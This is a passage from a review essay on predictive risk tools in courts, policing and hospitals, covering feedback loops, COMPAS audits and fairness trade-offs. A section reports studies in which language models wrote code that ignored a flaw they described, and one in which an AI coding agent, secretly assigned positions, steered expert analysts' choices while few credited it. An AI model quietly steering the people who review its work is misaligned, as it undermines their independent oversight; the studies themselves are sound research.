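The choice among these ways of handling missing outcomes shifted the predictions more than the choice of model did. So a vendor's choice of method, which a buyer may never hear about, can matter more than whether the product uses machine learning or a simple formula. The models were also weak. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored about 10 or 11 on defendants whose outcomes were known.

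Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the first two methods could serve as lower and upper bounds. For the ten defendants in the table, the bounds are 20% and 80%. If the judge swaps defendants 2 and 8, the bounds become 10% and 70%, which still contain the true figure of 50% that the usual correction misses. The width of the range equals the share of people in jail. Here it is 60 points, which is of little use to a judge, but in New Jersey it would be about four points for defendants as a whole.

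The assumption about hidden factors is more believable in some courts than in others. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a PSA trial in four Utah counties where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, so they could see what the judges saw. In Dane County, where lawyers argue in front of the commissioner, something said at the hearing could easily be missing from the data.

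Even a correct estimate of a defendant's risk if released gives a judge only part of the information needed to decide on bail. Imai and colleagues distinguish four groups of defendants: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those whose rearrest cash bail would prevent, and those whose rearrest it would cause. A defendant whose rearrest cash bail would prevent can have the same risk score as one it would not help. Their proposed "triage score" compares the outcomes under each decision and assigns a value to each, including the harm of detaining someone needlessly.

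### Records that follow the patrols

So far the distortion has come from people's past decisions. A crime forecast can also distort the data that will produce the next forecast.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police hold 60 past records from one and 40 from the other. Each day a program sends patrols to the district with more records, and officers record ten crimes there. After ten days the records stand at 160 and 40, so the first district's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%. After 100 days it is above 96%. Police never visit the second district, so they collect no records that could correct the imbalance.

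Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use seemed fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

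Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. This disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the program reproduced the pattern in the records. To study the loop, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the program sent police, and fed the extra records back in. The program's predictions that crime was concentrated in those places grew steadily stronger. The 20% was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) notes, the study did not use predictions that police had actually received.

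*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule than always choosing the top district. A single officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its records, so a district with 60 of the 100 records has a 60% chance of a visit. If the two districts have equal crime, the records never converge on the true 50:50 split. That district's share of the records stays at 60% on average, and where it settles in any one case depends on the starting records and on luck.

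Even a slight difference in crime between two districts leads the model to concentrate patrols in one of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second eventually receives all the patrols. Each visit there produces slightly more records, which lead to more visits and still more records.

This drift can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and none expire, a rough calculation from the model suggests that the second district reaches two-thirds of the records only after the total has grown about 1,500-fold. The drift is faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. In a simulation with expiring records and Oakland's estimated drug use, the model sent every patrol to the busier of two districts, which should have received 57% of them.

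As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that police visit often. If 90% of visits go to one of two districts, the program should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. If the districts have equal crime, 90 discoveries in the first and 10 in the second then become nine in each. The same filter brought PredPol's simulated forecasts close to the right ratio, although they remained noisy.

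A police force can apply the filter without access to the vendor's code. But it has to know which records came from patrols and how likely each district was to be patrolled, and a product connected straight to an ordinary crime database may not have that information. The filter also needs police to visit every district sometimes, so it would do nothing in the 160-to-40 example, where the second district produces no new records.

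### When victims supply the records

PredPol's defenders have a good reply to the Oakland study. The company told Mic, for *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Burglary victims, by contrast, call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field study in Pittsburgh, relies on a similar argument for violent crime but accepts that drug arrests could produce a feedback loop.

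The mathematics largely supports this reply, provided that victims' reports are accurate. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight in the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives the district with the lower rate 46.4% of patrols, close to the 47.6% that its share of crime would justify. Without the reports, it ends up with none. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely. The error grows with the difference between the districts' crime rates. In their simulations, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with reports.

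Victims report crime at different rates in different places, as Kristian Lum pointed out in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and others that simulated crime in Bogotá, then removed the share that victims in each district typically leave unreported. Districts with low reporting received too few predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime levels. This error can occur without a feedback loop, and it leaves people with too little police protection rather than too much police attention.

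In a simulation using real crime records from Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, which marks the places where past crimes cluster. They tested eight set-ups, each over 300 simulated days. Officers found some crimes on patrol in all eight, and in four of them victims also reported 40% of all crimes. Both PredPol and the ordinary maps produced feedback. PredPol was the most accurate in seven set-ups and usually the fairest on average. But it spread patrols less evenly over time in all eight, so it might do worse over a longer period.

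The direction of the bias also changed with the data. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most set-ups when it used all crimes. A city therefore can't assume that Oakland's result will apply to it, or that keeping its old maps will protect it from feedback.

These simulations show that a loop can arise under stated conditions, but the conditions may not hold in a real city. Semsar and colleagues treat the police database as a complete list of crimes and assume the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood. Their simulated patrols also never prevent a crime. If real patrols deter offenders, extra visits could reduce the number of records from a district and weaken the loop. Measuring this deterrent effect takes field trials. The other main condition is that sending more patrols produces more records. A police force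 can check this in its own files by counting how many records come from patrols and whether the number rises when it sends more officers.

### When the same person is scored again

Unlike a crime forecast, the PSA has fixed weights that are not updated with new arrests. But a person's PSA score can still affect their later scores. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) cites a Philadelphia study which found that jail before trial made conviction more likely. A conviction adds points to the next PSA score, so a person jailed because of a high score may score even higher if they are arrested again.

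Laufer models a series of risk assessments. Everyone starts with a 50% chance of a high-risk label, and each label shifts the chance of a high-risk label next time, with early labels having the largest effect. After one assessment, a person labelled high-risk has a 67% chance of getting that label again, while an identical person labelled low-risk has a 33% chance of being labelled high-risk. After two matching labels, the chances are 75% and 25%. In his simulations, a between-group bias too small for a standard validation study to detect grew into a visible gap over repeated decisions. Such studies usually follow people for a year or two after a single score, so they would miss this growth. However, Laufer chose how much each label shifts these chances, and a label's real effect on a person's later record could be much smaller.

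## Surveys, interviews and experiments on how models are built and tested

Critics of easy integration expect agencies that can plug in a finished model to skip the checks they would have done when building one. Courts and police forces publish little about how they test their tools. US hospitals report more, and they are a useful comparison because many of them, like counties, get predictive models ready-made from the company that runs their records system.

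### Hospitals that buy and hospitals that build

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, as McDill reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. According to MedTech Dive, 79% of the hospitals using models had some from their records vendor, 59% had some from other companies, and just over half had built some themselves. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test.

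Critics would predict that pattern, but money could also explain it, because a hospital that can afford to employ data scientists can both build and test models. The survey can't separate the two explanations. Many hospitals had models from several sources, and each hospital reported only what share of all its models it had tested, so the answers don't show whether it tested the models it built, the ones it bought or both.

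Most of the apparent rise in testing from 2023 to 2024 comes from a different way of counting. The 2024 figures, with 82% of users testing for accuracy and 74% for bias, include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while the 2023 figures of 61% and 44% seem to cover only those that tested all or most. On the looser count, the 2023 figures were 80% and 73%. On the stricter count, testing for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% and testing for bias from 44% to 57%. The headline finding that fewer than half of hospitals tested for bias in 2023 therefore probably holds only on the stricter count.

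The survey reworded its question about use between 2023 and 2024 but kept the same question about testing. In 2023 hospitals chose from a single list, while in 2024 they answered yes or no separately for machine learning and for simpler models, which may have prompted a few more to say yes. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%.

The next table uses the strict count for accuracy. The last column is the share of hospitals that use models multiplied by the share of those hospitals that had not tested all or most of their models.

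| Hospitals | Use models, 2023 → 2024 | Users that tested all or most | All hospitals using models without that testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% → 71% | 63% → 71% | 24% → 21% |
| In a hospital group | 81% → 86% | 66% → 76% | 28% → 21% |
| Independent | 31% → 37% | 44% → 41% | 17% → 22% |
| With the leading records vendor | 87% → 90% | 69% → 80% | 27% → 18% |
| With another vendor | 48% → 50% | 53% → 52% | 23% → 24% |

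Overall, use of models grew and use of poorly tested models shrank. Customers of the leading vendor test the most, though they probably also have the easiest access to ready-made models, since 90% of those that use models get them from their records company. That counts against the simple claim that easy tools lead to less checking. Independent hospitals fit the critics' account better, because their use of models rose but their testing did not. At the end of 2024 they were slightly more likely than hospitals in a group to have models they had not properly tested.

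The hospitals reported all of this themselves, and MedTech Dive notes that they may have overstated their testing. In 2024, 15% of users could not say whether their hospital had tested accuracy, and only about 3% said it had tested nothing. For-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy, testing for bias and later monitoring at almost identical rates (83%, 83% and 81%), which suggests that a large chain may have answered for many of them at once.

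### The sepsis model after its bad results

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis tool gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic had advertised 0.76 to 0.83, so some hospitals got roughly the advertised performance, but a buyer could not know whether it was one of them without testing the tool.

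The tool may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly reflected what the doctor knew. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed such problems, used a more flexible type of model and let each hospital tune it on data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, with an improvement at every site. Epic changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to local tuning alone.

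False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 of every 100 flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even with a model tuned on its own patients.

The old version also remained in use after the bad news about it. Each hospital had to decide to switch, and in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, compared with 95 that used the new one.

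Comparable national figures on bail tools are hard to find. Local validation of the PSA is optional, and counties probably test less than hospitals do because testing is harder for them. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a county may wait months for a case to end and never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released.

### Errors that specialists made by hand

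Building a model slowly and with experts did not prevent serious errors in the past. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for a 2021 paper, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They used "data cascade" to mean a data problem that goes unnoticed early on and causes growing trouble later, often after people have started using the model. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and more than 40% had experienced one that arose because the builders knew too little about the field where the model would be used.

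A bail model could easily start a cascade of this kind. Suppose a court's software records a missed hearing whenever a defendant is absent, even if the defendant was in another county's jail that day. Unlike a clerk, a programmer who receives only the finished spreadsheet would not know this, and the model would learn to rate people whom police arrest often as unreliable about coming to court.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collected reviews that had found "leakage" affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Leakage means that a model had access during training to information it would not have when making real predictions. For example, a model that predicts missed hearings would appear very accurate if its inputs included arrest warrants, because judges often issue a warrant after a missed hearing. Kapoor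 and Narayanan also corrected the errors in several papers that had claimed machine learning predicted civil wars much better than decades-old statistical methods, and the advantage disappeared.

Their later running list grew to more than 600 papers in 30 fields. That count depends on where reviewers had looked, so it is not an error rate. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published a 32-item checklist for reporting this kind of work. It can help authors and reviewers who use it, but not an agency that builds a model privately and publishes no paper.

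### Asking a language model to build the risk score

An analyst who once needed weeks to build a model can now ask a chatbot to write the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, examined whether that code would predict the right thing. They tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

The test concerned decision dependency, the distortion that arises when earlier decisions shape the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston used three settings:

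- a child-welfare hotline deciding which families to investigate;
- a health system choosing patients for extra care;
- an employment service choosing people for job training.

In each setting, the useful forecast is what would happen to a person without the help, but the records include both people who received help and people who did not. A standard solution is to train the model only on those who did not, much as a bail model can learn only from released defendants. Zhang and Coston also accepted two other methods of estimating the same quantity.

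Every prompt described the data, listed the columns, gave ten sample rows and asked for Python code. The most basic child-welfare prompt asked for a model to predict which children would be reported to the hotline again within six months, to "inform future screening decisions". It mentioned that investigated families had received services such as counselling and home visits, but not that these services could distort the records. Six other versions gave progressively more help. Zhang and Coston sent each prompt to each model 30 times and collected 9,240 responses, including some for a second version of the child-welfare data. The table shows how often the code used an accepted method.

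| Help in the prompt | Older models: child welfare / health / jobs | Newer models: child welfare / health / jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% / 20% | 23% / 2% / 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | 51% / 57% / 51% | 100% / 99% / 99% |
| The same, plus a brief statement of the target | 56% / 67% / 79% | 99% / 99% / 100% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 68% / 72% / 78% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
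| Target and assumption in mathematical notation | 93% / 96% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Instruction to train only on people who got no help | 99% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Target, assumption and method together | 99% / 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

For the newer models, one paragraph of plain English accounted for nearly all of the difference. It explained, with no need for statistics, that the score would guide decisions about whether to investigate, that investigation might protect the child, and that staff would see the score before deciding. But whoever writes that paragraph has to know how the hotline works and realise that this matters. An experienced caseworker might well do so, but a purchasing officer probably would not.

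The newer models often described the problem without solving it. When the prompt gave no help, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that ignored this. Most of those responses did warn that the predictions did not apply to children who had not been investigated. Added together, the counts show that roughly a third of all child-welfare responses to prompts without help had faulty code and no such explicit warning.

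How often a chatbot used an accepted method also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 24 of 30 unguided child-welfare responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 and GPT-6 Sol in 3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. A county that picked its chatbot for its price, or because it came with the office software, would have no reason to know about these differences.

In healthcare, where the score was 2%, including the patients who had received the extra care would barely change most predictions, because they made up only about 0.9% of the patients in those records. The child-welfare error is much larger, because the hotline had investigated about half the children. In that invented data, the average risk without an investigation was 30%, but a model trained on all the children would estimate it at nearer 20%. Bail is closer to the child-welfare case wherever judges jail a large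 share of defendants.

The newer models did best without help on the job-training data, which economists have used for decades to study this problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' own training data included it. Unguided models might do well on bail for the same reason, since researchers have written a lot about it, but the study did not test them on bail. A county's own records are also less likely than published data to have been in the models' training data.

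Even an accepted method assumes that the files leave out nothing important, which is doubtful for a court hearing. When the prompt said to train only on people who got no help, 21% of the newer models' responses that used an accepted method named at least one assumption behind it, compared with 2% for the older models.

Zhang and Coston asked the older models whether their code had this flaw. In 306 of the 410 cases where the code was wrong, the reply was that the approach did not try to deal with the problem. The reply was the same in 104 of the 830 cases where the code was right. Replies also depended on the form of the question. In 331 cases, the reply was "not applicable" when Zhang and Coston asked for a percentage, but gave a level of confidence when they asked for a choice from a list of phrases. It is worthwhile for an analyst to ask the chatbot about the flaw, but someone still has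 to read the code.

Zhang and Coston did not run the code or watch anyone use it, and a real analyst might notice the flaw and ask the model again. Another language model scored the responses, though on the main measure it agreed with a human author in 104 of 105 checks of the newer models. The largest uncertainty is how long the results will hold, because models released only weeks or months apart differed sharply and the next ones may solve this problem unprompted. Those models could still use a bad target, such as arrests instead of crimes, but the study did not examine the choice of target.

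### When the expert has an AI agent

Most agencies would say that a qualified person reviews what the AI produces. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independent such a reviewer is. They recruited 50 professionals trained in estimating cause and effect and had them work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

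The analysts had to make four technical choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For every analyst and every choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, adds that the agent had instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

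Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston note that analysts chose it 92% of the time when deciding what to measure. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

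The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect than the technical choices, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a further analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A supervisor who read only the recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

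A county analyst building or testing a bail tool faces similar choices, such as whether to count a defendant who arrives a day late as having missed court, and whether to include people whom police released without a hearing. Each choice can change the measured failure rate, and an agent will usually suggest what to do.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. More importantly, both options were always reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial does not show that experts would accept a wrong target from an agent. Together with Zhang and Coston's results, however, the trial makes this a serious possibility, because an unguided agent often starts with the wrong target and experts seldom overrule it on what to measure.

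There is also evidence that the agent helped. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that serious flaws appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and that the work took a median of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that only 11 analysts worked without AI and that they had chosen to do so, which makes the comparison weak. Still, if even part of the difference is real, a county that bans such agents might get more independent judgment but also more coding errors.

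### Asking for the prediction itself

An official could also ask a general-purpose language model whether to release someone, without building a model for the task. The little research on this is mostly discouraging. Zhang and Coston summarise a study by Mallari and others, in which language models generally predicted reoffending less well than people and traditional statistical models did. Instructions meant to reduce bias sometimes changed the predictions in unintended ways.

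In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models that accept both pictures and text. They translated descriptions of Indian bail cases from Hindi and paired each one with photographs of prisoners from Illinois. The model had to answer yes or no to bail. The photographs were deliberately unrelated to the cases, so a sound model would ignore them.

All four models performed poorly without extra training. They were highly confident in about 68% of the cases where they denied bail to someone whom the court had released, so an official who trusted confident answers would have trusted most of these mistakes. The models performed considerably better when Basu and colleagues gave them similar past cases and trained them further on bail decisions. A ready-made chatbot lets an agency avoid this kind of specialist work.

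The models were small when the study appeared and are now well behind the best available, so current systems may do much better. But stronger models would not fix the study's scoring method. Basu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the court's decision and did not check whether the accused later returned to court, so a model that repeated every mistake the judges made could still score perfectly.

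### What knowledge of the field adds

Defenders of easy tools can fairly object that experts built many of the tools critics attack. Specialists at Epic built the first sepsis model. Experts built the widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score because the health system had spent less on them for the same level of need. Trained researchers wrote the flawed civil-war papers, which passed peer review.

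The objection shows that a tool built by experts is not necessarily safe, but it is a much weaker argument against testing. In each of these examples, outsiders found the flaw by comparing the scores with what happened to people or by rerunning the analysis. A cheap tool tested on local outcomes may be safer than an expensive, untested one.

Knowledge of the field seems to help people who use AI. Anthropic's economic researchers studied how people use Claude Code and found that domain experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding skill did not bring the same advantage. The study was observational and people chose their own tasks, so experts may have picked problems they knew the agent could solve. Still, the result fits Zhang and Coston's, where the useful addition was a description of how the hotline works.

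Experiments with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues support the same conclusion. Giving the radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. The data analysts did nearly the opposite, so a court has to observe how its staff use a tool rather than assume they will rely on it too much or too little.

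Experience offers only limited protection against a bad suggestion. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, and the agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

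## Audits of risk scores used in courts, prisons and probation

An audit compares risk scores that officials have already given with what people went on to do. It needs only the old scores and later arrest records, so outsiders can sometimes carry one out without the agency's help. An audit may find a design fault, where the formula itself predicts badly or makes different errors for different groups. It may also find an installation fault, where the agency's staff or software produce something other than what the designers intended. It can't show whether the scores changed how anyone was treated, which requires a trial or a natural experiment.

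### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known audit examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people's risk of rearrest from 1 to 10. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began using it in 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced a new charge within two years.

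The companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), counts a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person will reoffend. The results for the two largest groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
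| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The tool misclassified similar shares of Black and white defendants (36% and 33%), but it made different errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and among those who did, it gave white defendants low scores more often than Black defendants.

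Angwin and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that held age, gender, criminal history and later offending constant. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score for general reoffending. That result is less secure than those in the table. ProPublica's regression assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) partly reconstructed the secret formula and concluded that it does not. Black defendants in US data tend to be younger, so if a regression models the effect of age incorrectly, part of that effect can appear to be an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues allowed for a curved age effect, they found no clear sign that COMPAS depended on race in any other way.

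*Machine Bias* opens with a pair of cases that has the same weakness, because the two people differ in age as well as race. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions, was 41 and scored 3 after shoplifting.

### The replies

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, published a technical reply. *Response to ProPublica*, issued under the company's later name, equivant, objects that the error rates don't account for the two groups' different base rates. The company preferred the comparison in the last row of the table, where flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend.

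Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS ranked people by risk about equally well among Black and white defendants, with an AUC of roughly 0.7. They also checked whether the same score corresponded to a different chance of rearrest in the two groups, the usual way to look for bias in educational and psychological tests, and found no evidence of bias against Black defendants. They criticised ProPublica for treating medium scores as predictions of crime, since a court might well release someone with a score of 5.

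The threshold affects the size of the gap, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed because they calculated different rates, not because either made an arithmetic mistake. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe calculated how many of the flagged people reoffended.

### Why one tool could pass one test and fail the other

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two calculations are connected. The connection needs four quantities:

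- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a flag.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

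FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups, say 0.6 and 0.35, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correct flags (65% of reoffenders) | 390 | 312 |
| False flags (two for every three correct) | 260 | 208 |
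| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool's designers did not treat the groups differently, yet a person who does not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% without missing more of its reoffenders, the tool would have to be more accurate for that group, with a PPV of 69%. A flag would then mean a 69% risk of reoffending in the first group and a 60% risk in the second, the kind of inequality that Northpointe's test is meant to detect.

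In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score cannot generally meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score for non-reoffenders is the same in both groups. The only exceptions are when the score predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

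The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap the base rates can explain. If both groups had the overall PPV of 61% and the overall FNR of 37%, their base rates of 51% and 39% would produce false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. ProPublica found a gap of about 21 points.

The gap can still do harm, because a false positive can deprive someone of their liberty. A county that cares most about avoiding this could set a higher threshold and accept more missed reoffenders, or set different thresholds for different groups and accept that a flag would mean a different level of risk in each. The mathematics only rules out meeting every fairness criterion at once. It also takes the recorded base rates as given. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other,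 so the recorded base rates are 32% and 24%. A tool that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group a third riskier, although both groups offended at the same rate.

### Flaws in the audit's own data

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. Downey's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study, loads the 7,214 rows with one line of code and reproduces the main results. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a mistake in the two-year file. Among people scored late in the period, the file includes those who had already reoffended but leaves out those who had not reoffended and had been followed for less than two years. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to about 36%.

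Barenstein's correction leaves the false positive and false negative rates essentially unchanged, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. It does lower the share of flagged people who reoffended, from the 61% ProPublica reported to about 52%, assuming the same error rates. COMPAS overall therefore looks weaker on the kind of measure its vendor prefers than either ProPublica or the vendor reported.

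By then the file had become a standard test for new methods of making algorithms fair. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that many researchers use the file without knowing how its records arose. Arrests stand in for crimes and earlier decisions shape the recorded outcomes, so a researcher may remove a disparity in the data without making any court fairer. They want people who work on such data to learn about the justice system that produced it. Their criticism closely resembles the critics' case against easy integration, but it concerns a dataset that is easy to plug in.

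Easy integration is a poor explanation for the problems with COMPAS, because agencies have to buy it and the full assessment has 137 questions, some of which staff ask in an interview. No one published an independent check of its errors by race before the scores affected people. Angwin and colleagues report that New York State began a probation pilot in 2001 but published no full statistical evaluation until 2012, and even that did not examine racial differences. Florida State University validated the tool locally for Broward's sheriff, but only in 2010, two years after it was introduced there. The expense and effort of using COMPAS did not lead these agencies to check it early, and its secret formula made it harder for anyone else to do so.

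Secrecy also makes individual errors hard to challenge. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS scores are often wrong because someone entered the wrong answers. A New York parole board denied release to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, after an evaluator answered one of his COMPAS questions incorrectly. He could identify the mistake but could not find out how much it raised his score.

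### Can untrained people do as well?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, questioned whether COMPAS was worth using. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right.

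In Dressel and Farid's study, the average participant predicted reoffending correctly about 62% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%. Taking the majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant raised accuracy to 67%. The majority view had a false positive rate of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, even though participants were not told anyone's race. A gap like this would be expected from Chouldechova's equation when the base rates differ.

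They then built a model with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, and it was right 67% of the time. Northpointe's successor replied that the risk score uses about six inputs and that the rest of the 137 questions serve other purposes, such as planning treatment. Even so, the result favours simple tools. A county that wanted only a prediction of rearrest would have gained no accuracy from the longer, more expensive assessment, and anyone could check a two-factor formula by hand.

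The comparison with lay people has held up less well. Holsinger and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 rejoinder that COMPAS did beat the average individual, and that courts do not ask 20 people about each defendant. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) posed a larger challenge. It repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets it tested. The difference was greatest when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right, which is closer to a judge's situation. Algorithms also made better use of descriptions with more risk factors.

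In one of these comparisons, the algorithm was right about violent rearrest almost 90% of the time and people only about 60%. But always predicting no violent rearrest would have been about as accurate as the algorithm. The result does show that people without feedback predict violence far too often, which could put many people in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the wider research on humans and algorithms mixed. Experiments like these simplify what a judge sees, while researchers who study real decisions have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released.

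### How accurate risk scores are overall

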